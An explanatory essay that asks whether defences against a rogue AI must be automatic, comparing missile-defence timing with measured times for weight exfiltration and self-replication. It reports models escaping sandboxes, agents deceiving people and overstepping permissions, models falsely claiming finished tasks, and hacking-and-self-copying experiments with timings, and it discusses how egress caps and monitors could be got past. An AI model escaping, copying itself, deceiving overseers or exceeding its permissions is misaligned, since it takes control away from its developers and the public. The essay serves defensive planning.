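# How fast a rogue AI would act, and whether the response must be automatic

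## Why do missile defences fire without waiting for a person?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and beyond what they permit, whatever its motive. The threat has four phases. In the escape phase, the AI gets out of the computers where its operators meant to keep it, typically by copying out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it on suitable hardware. In the spread phase, it sets up copies of itself on more machines. In the resource-gathering phase, the copies get the money and computing power they need to keep running. In the attack phase, the AI does the harm that people feared. A real case may skip some phases or go through them in a different order.

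People who notice an AI system misbehaving need time to work out what is going on, choose a response and carry it out. If the AI could finish a phase before they were done, the only response that would work is one that a machine takes by itself, on authority people gave it beforehand. Many warships already carry guns that work this way. They find, track and shoot down incoming missiles without a person deciding to fire, because the missiles are seconds away. Some people argue that a rogue AI would also move too fast for human decision, so the defence against it must be automatic too. Whether they are right depends on how long each phase lasts, and also on some features of missile defence that have nothing to do with duration.

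A version of this argument was familiar in computer security before the current generation of AI systems. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) is a NATO group's design for software agents that would hunt malware inside weapons and command networks. It assumes that counter-reactions have to start at the speed at which those systems operate, because humans decide complex issues too slowly. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) likewise reason that a defensive AI needs considerable autonomy because attacks can run "far too fast for human-in-the-loop" decisions. For war in general, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a spiral in which AI speeds up combat, and faster combat pushes militaries to hand more decisions to AI. One of its examples is MonsterMind,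 a US National Security Agency project that a leak exposed in 2014. MonsterMind was meant to detect and block cyberattacks on its own, and there was talk of later letting it strike back as well.

"Machine speed" is a misleading phrase, though, because the speed of a single step is a poor guide to how long a whole phase takes. A program completes a step in a tiny fraction of a second, but a phase may take a great many steps or have to wait for something slow, like a large file transfer. There are measured durations for whole phases, some from the runaway agents of July 2026, and missile defence shows what to compare them with.

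### The window and the loop

The engagement window is the time between when a defender can first stop a threat and when the threat does its harm. The response loop is the sequence of detecting, identifying, deciding and acting, and also the time it takes. A defence works only if the response loop is shorter than the engagement window.

The time a gun has to stop an incoming missile is the gun's range divided by the missile's speed. If the gun can hit targets out to 2 km, a missile at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, crosses that distance in 6.7 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 2.2 seconds. Figures for real weapons are similar. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, a dossier on the US Navy's close-range gun, gives the gun's range as a couple of miles and the speed of the missiles it may face as half a mile to a mile per second. At those speeds, a missile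 crosses two miles in two to four seconds.

The defender has even less time than these numbers indicate. The last useful shot comes some way before impact, because the rounds take time to reach the missile, and a missile that breaks up very close to a ship can still hit it with fragments.

If the loop takes T seconds and the missile flies at v metres per second, the missile covers v × T metres before the defenders fire. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-drilled crew needs ten seconds to notice a new radar track, agree that it is hostile and open fire. In that time the slower missile covers 3 km and the faster one 9 km. The gun reaches only 2 km, so the crew would be too late to stop either. If training halved the crew's time to five seconds, they would have under two seconds left to shoot down the slower missile and would still be too late for the faster one.

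A defender in this position can respond faster or start shooting earlier. Taking the person out of the deciding step speeds up the response, but so does shortening the acting step. SeaRAM, a missile launcher built on the same mounting as the gun, fires its missiles on a flat path, which according to Defense Industry Daily saves precious seconds over a vertical launch. Weapons with longer range let the defender start shooting earlier. The gun's manufacturer has looked into a laser with about three times the gun's range, which would give the defender about three times as long to respond. Longer-range missiles allow an even earlier first shot.

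Waiting for permission also takes up part of many response loops. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memo deals with slow approvals for buying and fielding these weapons and does not automate the decision to fire. An organisation that takes weeks to approve a defence can cut most of its response time without automating anything.

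People can be too slow in two different ways. A crew may be unable to perceive and react within two seconds, as in missile defence at close range, and no reform will change that. An institution may also be too slow because it can't get the right person on the phone before morning, a delay that reform can do a lot to fix.

### What the Phalanx does by itself

The gun is the Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with its own radar. The Navy first installed it in 1980, aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea, so automatic fire at sea is well over forty years old. The Phalanx is a point defence, meaning a weapon that protects one ship, base or small area by destroying incoming threats at close range. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Navy laboratory that tests the gun, describes it as a last line of protection when a threat is seconds from impact, with automated responses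 quicker than human reactions.

The U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* lists the functions that the Phalanx performs on its own: search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The radar searches the sky and sea around the ship and detects a moving object. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat and tracks it closely enough to predict where it will be when the rounds arrive. Then the gun fires. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim by the gap between the two, a method Defense Industry Daily calls closed-loop spotting. In kill assessment, the system checks whether the target is finished, after which the gun can turn to the next one.

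That list covers the detecting, identifying and acting steps of the response loop, but has no separate entry for deciding. In automatic mode, the gun engages an object that meets the criteria for a threat. The people who set those criteria, possibly years before, made the decision along with whoever put the gun into that mode.

The crew still chooses whether the Phalanx fires autonomously or under manual command. The choice depends on whether a missile launch is likely in those waters and whether friendly aircraft or civilian traffic are nearby. A radar mounted on a gun is poorly suited to judging these things, and officers can take minutes or hours over them. Once they have decided that anything fast and incoming should be shot at, they leave the Phalanx only the narrow, fast task of detecting whether a particular object fits that description.

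This is a pre-delegated response, an action that people have authorised a machine to take by itself under set conditions. People still make the judgement, but they make it earlier, when there is time.

Automatic firing is limited by ammunition, because a gun that wastes bursts on false targets will soon have none left for real ones. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds at the full rate of 4,500 a minute. Against small boats and drones, the gun fires 3,000 a minute, so the rounds last 31 seconds.

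### One missile, about five seconds out

The clearest recent example comes from the Red Sea. On 30 January 2024, Houthi militants in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injury or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. CENTCOM did not name the weapon used to shoot it down. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) cites a CNN report in which four officials said that a Phalanx had destroyed the missile about a mile from the ship. A senior defence official then confirmed to Military Times (2024) that the missile had come within a nautical mile before the Phalanx stopped it.

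Tollast puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second. If the missile was one of these, it was five to six seconds from the ship when the gun destroyed it.

Such a close intercept was unusual. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that no US warship had needed its Phalanx before in that campaign, and that destroyers had been intercepting such missiles at eight miles or more. At the same speed, a missile covers eight miles in 42 seconds, which is short but enough time for a trained crew with a clear radar picture to make a decision. The Gravely's missile flew for about 37 seconds within the range where a longer-range weapon would normally have stopped it, and the official declined to tell Military Times why the ship ended up using its gun.

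CENTCOM also did not disclose whether the gun was in automatic mode or a sailor gave the command. The episode is therefore good evidence of how short a window can get, but not that a person would have failed in it. It also shows that the Navy uses the automatic gun as a backstop behind slower layers, which handled the earlier missiles. An AI defence modelled on the Phalanx should include those outer layers too.

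### Approving each shot, or supervising the gun

People tend to use "human control" for two different arrangements. In the first, which people in the field often call "human in the loop", a person must approve each target before the weapon fires. In the second, often called "human on the loop", the weapon picks targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets an operator has selected. It calls a weapon of the second kind an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system".

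If a weapon needs a person's approval to fire, a crew that is distracted, confused or late will let the missile through. A weapon that needs only supervision will fire unless the crew stops it, even when it shouldn't. With only two to seven seconds to act, the crew will probably do nothing, so navies have to choose which mistake to risk by default. They have chosen to risk firing wrongly rather than letting a missile through.

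Supervision gives a person less control than they might expect, because if 2.2 seconds is too short to approve a shot, it is also too short to veto one. The directive's definition seems to allow for this. It requires that operators be able to terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but not that they be able to prevent the first burst. The supervisor of a Phalanx can shut down a gun that has malfunctioned, or switch it to manual after one mistake.

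An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, goes further and objects to the whole vocabulary of loops. It argues that these terms falsely imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the judgement that counts is the one people make before they deploy a weapon. This fits the Phalanx well, but it fits less well when conditions change a lot between when a system is switched on and when it acts, because the earlier judgement then rests on outdated information. A ship's crew can look at the radar and turn the gun off when a friendly helicopter approaches. It is much less obvious that the operators of an automatic defence on a computer network would be as well informed.

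Even specialists mix these arrangements up. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and responds that "he is simply wrong". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

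### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The directive's general rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, cites an earlier government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term. Critics think the term is too flexible. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

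On procedure the directive is much more exact. A new autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development begins, and senior approval again before the military fields it. Some weapons skip this review, and one exemption describes the Phalanx almost perfectly. It covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- operators supervise the weapon and can intervene;
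- the weapon selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- the purpose is local defence of an installation with personnel, or of a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board;
- the attack is "time-critical", or is a "saturation" attack, one with so many incoming threats that they overwhelm the defence.

The exemption covers only the extra review by senior officials. These weapons still need testing, legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition process.

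Saturation, when many missiles arrive at once, also shortens the time available to deal with each one, even if none of them is faster. If four missiles enter a 2 km zone together at 300 metres per second, a single gun has 1.7 seconds for each. A crew that could comfortably handle one missile may have no chance against several at once.

Time pressure is one condition on that list, and the others restrict what the weapon may shoot at, where it may be used, and who must supervise it. The Department of Defense's 2012 version already had such restrictions. It allowed the same kind of defence but expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version loosened the restrictions slightly by also covering networked defence, in which the weapon need not be at the base it protects.

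The directive's first page of rules excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so the directive does not authorize automatic action against a rogue AI on computer networks, though its reasoning may carry over.

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to warn that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident, so that the United States would lose access to foreign bases. Automatic responses are predictable, so an enemy who knows what triggers one can set it off. A Senate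 panel has approved draft rules that, according to the Arms Control Association, would legally require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, and fail-safes for manual control.

### Why speed alone would not be enough

If the gun stood at the edge of a busy civilian airport and faced the same missile with the same seven seconds to respond, few commanders would leave it on automatic. So the lack of time cannot be the whole reason people accept automatic fire at sea.

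Missile defences also fire without waiting for a person partly because the threat is easy to recognise. An anti-ship missile flies fast and straight at the ship, and radar measures speed and direction well. Little else over open water moves like that, so the system can identify a missile by its motion without having to work out what anybody intends. Recognition can still fail. The directive's list of causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) reproduced in its review of the policy, includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and coding errors.

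The harm from a missile strike is also permanent, since nothing the crew does afterwards can bring back the sailors it kills. When defenders can undo the damage later, for example by restoring data from a backup, a slow human response leaves them with some repair work, and there is less reason to hurry.

A wrong shot is also usually tolerable. Over empty sea, a burst at a false target only wastes ammunition. Near people, engineers have had to make wrong shots safer. The land version of the Phalanx, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, because falling 20 mm bullets could kill people in the base or nearby towns. Mistakes can still be deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

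Leaders who believe that nuclear missiles are on the way would also have very little time to respond, but a mistaken response would be intolerable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats automated launch decisions as an especially grave danger.

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, q the chance that a person would respond in time, L the lasting loss if nobody stops a genuine threat, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Assume for simplicity that the automatic response always works and that the person never acts on a false alarm. Then automatic action has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting for a person has an expected cost of p × (1 − q) × L. Automatic action is the better policy when

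(1 − p) × C < p × (1 − q) × L.

If half the alarms are genuine and a person would never be in time (p = 0.5, q = 0), automatic action is better whenever a mistaken response does less harm than the loss it is meant to prevent. If half the alarms are genuine but a person would be in time nine times out of ten, the harm from a mistake must be less than a tenth of that loss. If a person would never be in time but only one alarm in a hundred is genuine, the harm must be about a hundredth of the loss or less, so unreliable alarms can make automatic action the worse choice even when people are always too slow.

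Booker and Musman propose a similar but far more developed approach for computer networks. Their defensive system simulates the network and plans its responses by weighing drawbacks against benefits, using preferences that human operators supply in advance. They start from the need for speed, but focus on accounting for the drawbacks of a response.

Each symbol in the inequality corresponds to a question that anyone proposing an automatic defence ought to answer:

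1. Is the engagement window shorter than the response loop?
2. Can a sensor recognise the threat reliably?
3. Is the harm irreversible once the window closes?
4. Is a mistaken response tolerable?

For close-range missile defence at sea, the answer to all four questions is yes, which makes it both an appealing comparison and a risky one. If the answer to the first question is no, there is time for a person to decide, and the other questions hardly matter. If the answer to any of the others is no, automation is still possible, but what the machine may do has to change. If recognition is poor, for instance, the machine might only raise an alarm or take a step that people can easily reverse.

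The test also has to be applied to each phase and each response separately. Disconnecting a single computer and shutting down an entire data centre are both possible responses to an AI that is copying out its weights. The time available, the sensor and the harm to be prevented are the same for both, but a false alarm does far more damage if it shuts down the data centre. "Should the response to a rogue AI be automatic?" is therefore too broad to answer, as "should warships fire automatically?" would be without specifying the weapon, the target and the location.

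## How long does it take an AI to escape and copy out its weights?

People use "escape" for three different events. An AI can reach the internet from a closed environment while its weights stay on the developer's servers. It can copy those weights to a machine outside the developer's control. It can also stay inside the developer's data centre and run unauthorised work there. Only copying the weights creates a version of the AI that the developer can't switch off.

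An AI that has found a way out can reach the internet almost instantly, because so little data has to move. In early April 2026, Mythos, a model Anthropic was testing, emailed the company's head of model safety, Sam Bowman, to tell him it was surfing the internet, according to *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). The OpenAI models that attacked a real company in July 2026 had also broken out of a test, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Finding the way out may take a while, but sending an email takes a fraction of a second, so defenders have no long transfer to interrupt. They can still shut down the servers the AI runs on, which works as long as it has no copy elsewhere.

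### Size divided by bandwidth

Copying the weights is slower because the file is so large. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the weights of the most capable models at terabytes. The copying time is

time = size ÷ bandwidth,

where bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A fast data-centre connection of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) moves that much in 80 seconds. At 1 Gbit/s the same file takes 2.2 hours, and at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), slower than many home connections, it takes about nine days.

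The developer controls the network connection, and so largely determines how long defenders have to stop the transfer. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, the developer can slow the threat down, and each tenfold cut in bandwidth gives defenders ten times as long to respond. Thinking faster doesn't let the AI send data faster than the connection allows.

A smaller file would copy faster, though. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates from tests on models well below frontier size that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times, which in its scenario cuts the copying time from months to days. RAND had already advised developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. The table shows how compression changes the copying time. Its last two rows are RAND's example limits,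 worked out for a one-terabyte model.

| Outbound limit | Full size (1 TB) | Ten times smaller | A hundred times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 8 seconds | under 1 second |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |

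A limit of 10 Mbit/s seems to leave a comfortable margin if the AI copies out the full file, but a much smaller one if the file is compressed. Under RAND's limits, copying out the weights would take at least ten weeks, even in the worst case listed.

Longer transfers also give defenders more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a transfer that lasts T days stays hidden with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a nine-day transfer has a 63% chance of finishing unnoticed and a 90-day transfer has a 1% chance. The formula treats the days as independent, so it probably overstates the chance of catching a slow transfer. A monitoring system that misses a pattern one day may well miss it the next for the same reason.

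### Caps on outbound traffic

RAND sorts its security recommendations into five levels, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker the system should withstand. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. One SL3 option lets approved researchers run any code on the weights if total output stays below, say, 1% of the size of the weights per year. At SL4, the limit covers every connection out of the protected site. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% a year, enforced by hardware such as a cable that can't carry more, and says that setting the figure properly will take more research.

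RAND also describes a more flexible version of the SL3 option, in which at most 50 researcher accounts can each output one gigabyte a month. If all 50 used their full quotas to send out weights, a terabyte would take 20 months. If the effective size of the weights were a tenth of that, it would take two months.

Such limits restrict how many users a company can serve with its model. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 137 megabytes a day, or roughly 23 million words. Brown and colleagues assume an average text-only user gets 5,000 words a day, so a site under this cap could serve only about 4,600 people. A developer could run many sites, but then it would have more copies of the weights to guard. RAND reports a "heated debate" about output limits among the experts it interviewed. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and had little effect on legitimate users, while others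 thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

The trade-off is easier for a developer that mainly uses its best model in-house. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for such a developer, one approaching fully automated AI research. They would cut the whole network off from the outside world and physically cap how much data can leave the inner area that holds the weights. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. They want the cap to work "even if attempts go undetected", and they class models that try to copy themselves out as an insider threat, though they leave countermeasures specific to misaligned AI to later versions. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't mean either company endorses the draft or has built any of this. The aim is for developers to be able to reach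 this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

Anthropic says that it limits outbound traffic from the computers that hold its weights. It announced "preliminary" limits on 22 May 2025, a date that Crouse (2025) gives in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying out the weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard to finish copying before detection, which suggests that they were not yet that low in 2025.

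Blocking suspicious traffic is a pre-delegated response, in which a machine does both the detecting and the acting. The cap needs no detection or decision, so it can't come too late or be set off by a false alarm, but it slows down legitimate work every day. The argument over whether a person or a machine should react to a rogue AI tends to leave out defences like the cap that don't depend on a reaction.

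Caps protect only large files. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the methods and know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. An AI that got only this knowledge out would still have to train a new model, and training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing power and data.

### Getting hold of the weights

An AI needs access to the file containing its weights before it can copy them. Being able to run a model doesn't automatically include permission to read its weights, and an AI agent normally works only with the tools and permissions it has been given. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to weights, and Google DeepMind planned to do the same, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that covers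 AI risk. For SL4, RAND recommends a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people can see the change and stop it. Unless the AI can bypass these rules, it has to wait for people, so slow human decisions help the defence.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could get past such protections. Its *RepliBench* benchmark divided self-replication into 20 families of tasks, in one of which an agent had to move a set of weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength. The accompanying paper, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, reports that models could do this under simple security setups, but AISI found that they still struggled with more realistic defences. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once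 in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard for escape, because in a real data centre the nine failures might alert someone. But the scores may also understate what the models could do, because some claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or refused once they noticed that the environment was simulated. RepliBench measured whether a model could do a task, not how many hours a real escape would take. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old and its failures are weak evidence about current models.

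Newer evidence is about related skills. 80,000 Hours says Mythos Preview found new vulnerabilities in operating systems and escaped the sandboxes (closed test environments) where Anthropic tried to confine it. This makes it harder to count on the model failing at the access step, so barriers such as a hardware cap matter more. But escaping a sandbox doesn't give an AI its weights or make the network faster.

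### Rogue work inside the company

A rogue AI may not need to escape, because its developer's data centre already has its weights and the hardware to run them. An escaped copy would have to find hardware elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the possibility of an AI going rogue without leaving its developer in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

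METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The motive was usually to finish a hard task or seem to, and agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to do so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

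The best estimate of how long such a deployment would last comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein thought a model trying to achieve anything meaningful would have to take so many actions that the company would catch it within a few days, or at most weeks. The model might take some small steps towards sabotage before then, but the company could find and reverse most of them. This is one person's judgement about one company, and nobody has timed a real case from start to finish.

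The reasoning behind it is fairly convincing, though. To spread and stay hidden for weeks, an agent has to get many steps right in a row, and one mistake can expose the operation. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 200 steps is only 13%. The agents METR studied were also poor judges of strategy. When Rein gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 plans that would work and 16 that wouldn't, they did little better than chance at telling them apart.

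This protection could disappear quickly as agents become more reliable. By the same arithmetic, a 99.9% success rate per step raises the chance of completing 200 steps to 82%. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", so its findings are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

Even so, suppose that "a few days" is still about right for the human delay, and that the AI gets hold of the weights and starts copying them out on its first day. Over an uncapped 1 Gbit/s connection, it would finish the same day, well before anyone noticed. Under a cap of 1% of the file a year, it would have sent out about a ten-thousandth of the file after four days. Whether the delay is disastrous or harmless would therefore depend on the data centre's upload cap.

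### Once the weights are out

Nobody can reliably undo a finished copy. The developer might find one server and get its owner to delete the file, but it could never be sure there were no others. According to RAND, by 2024 the weights of one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked and could not be recalled, although these were ordinary leaks and not escapes by an AI.

At that moment the developer loses control. The copy does nothing until it runs on suitable hardware, so further harm depends on the later phases, each with its own engagement window. Stopping a transfer halfway also helps a great deal if Brown and colleagues are right to assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. But RAND warns that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, so defenders should not plan to use the whole transfer time.

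Anyone can copy the weights of an openly downloadable model from the day of its release. RAND leaves these models out of its study because securing particular copies no longer has any value. A rogue AI built on such a model skips the escape phase, since anyone can download a terabyte in 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s and no developer can interrupt the transfer. Caps and two-person rules don't apply, so the defence has to start with the spread phase.

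For models that developers do keep private, the automatic response that most resembles the Phalanx is blocking a single large outbound transfer:

1. On a fast, uncapped connection, the window is 80 seconds or less, too short for a person to investigate and decide. Under one of RAND's caps it is weeks at the very least, and people have plenty of time.
2. The threat is fairly easy to recognise, because a terabyte leaving the building stands out. Developers do sometimes copy whole models on purpose, for instance to set up a new data centre, but RAND wants several people to approve each such copy in advance. The system could then treat any other transfer of that size as suspect. Slower or smaller transfers are harder to recognise, and for those the cap matters more.
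3. The harm is irreversible once the copy is complete.
4. A mistake is tolerable, since staff can restart a legitimate transfer that the system blocked.

So on a fast connection, the answer to all four questions is yes. Automatic blocking is worthwhile even if the great majority of alarms are false, because a false alarm causes a few hours' delay, while a missed theft means permanently losing control of a frontier model.

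By contrast, if Rein's estimate holds, people have days to act against rogue work inside the company, the developer can reverse most of the damage, and the agents' activity may look like the legitimate work of thousands of other agents. In this case, automated systems are most useful for raising the alarm, and people can decide what to shut down. But those days would not help if the AI copied out its weights in the meantime.

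An AI that breaks out to the internet leaves people no time to respond, but the signal can be very clear. If a test environment is supposed to have no outside connection, any traffic leaving it is a sign that something has gone wrong. An automatic system can cut the environment off immediately, and if the alarm was false, the company loses only one test run.

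## How fast could a rogue AI spread from machine to machine?

A rogue AI with only one copy, on one server, stops when somebody switches that server off. In the spread phase, each new copy can set up more copies. Researchers usually describe the speed of spread by the doubling time, which is how long the number of copies takes to double.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, have spread for decades, and the fastest doubled the number of infected machines in seconds. AI systems that copy their weights to each new machine spread much more slowly. In one 2026 test, each copy took about an hour, and Anthropic expects that the number of infected machines would double every few days if the AI spread through cheap household devices.

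### Why a tiny program can spread in seconds

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began attacking machines running a Microsoft database program, for which Microsoft had already released a fix. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in total. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic clogged networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working.

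The whole program was 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph. It fit in a single 404-byte packet, and one packet was enough to infect a machine. Infected machines sent these packets to random addresses without waiting for a reply. The internet had roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, so only about one packet in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine, but a machine on a 100 Mbit/s connection could send more than 30,000 packets a second. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was ten times as long and had to wait for a reply from each address, and the number of machines it had infected doubled every 37 minutes.

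Model weights are far too big to send to random addresses, as Slammer did with its packets. The largest model in the 2026 copying test takes up about 119 GB, nearly 300 million times as much as a Slammer packet. Sending it once over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes 2.6 hours, using the same calculation as for escape (size divided by bandwidth). To run on a new machine, an AI has to find a suitable one, break in, transfer the weights, install the software that runs them and start the model.

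Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had long since infected almost every machine it could. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concludes that administrators cannot keep up with a worm this fast, so the defence has to be automatic. *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a Princeton CITP blog post, likewise argued that only a widespread automatic shutdown could stop such a worm. A tiny worm could in theory spread even faster. In a simulation in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004), a version of Slammer that started with a list of all one million vulnerable machines reached 95% of them in 510 milliseconds.

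So people can't respond in time to a worm like Slammer, just as they can't in the last two miles of a missile's flight. Blocking Slammer did little harm because little important traffic used the same channel. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did. An automatic filter would therefore have been the right policy for Slammer, but possibly the wrong one for an equally fast worm that spread over the web's channel.

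An AI could also write a small worm that spreads on its own. In an Anthropic test in August 2026, competing AI agents wrote self-replicating malware within hours. Once released, such a program might spread at a pace closer to Slammer's, so a rogue AI that attacks with ordinary malware may well leave people no time to respond. But the worm wouldn't contain a copy of the AI. To run on the infected machines, the AI would still have to copy its weights onto each one, and most of them couldn't run it.

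### About an hour per copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Each run started with an agent on one machine and a single instruction to break into a second machine, which ran a website with a security weakness, and install a full working copy there. Nobody stepped in after the instruction was given. A full copy consisted of the weights, the software that runs them and the program that lets the model act as an agent. The run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

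| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
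| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights, which are openly downloadable. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break in and install a model, which is most of the skill that self-copying requires. Some models often refused the task, including GPT-5.4, which did so in 46 of 82 runs.

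Breaking into a machine was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run where it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 16% of those runs. The next version, released three months later, produced one in 81%. Because models are improving so fast, results from spring 2026 are a poor guide to how often the best models would fail now.

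The most useful result on speed comes from an experiment by Air and colleagues, in which Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers prompted the model once, on the first machine. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and started the new copy, which then attacked the third, and so on. Each target had a different weakness that the model had to find. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers give a range of 30 to 60 minutes per copy for their experiments.

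Only the newest copy in the chain spread to another machine each time, so the number of copies grew from one to four. The number would double every 54 minutes only if every copy kept finding and taking over new machines at the same pace. The chain also shows the pace when everything goes well. If one attempt in three works, three in a row will succeed about once in 27 tries.

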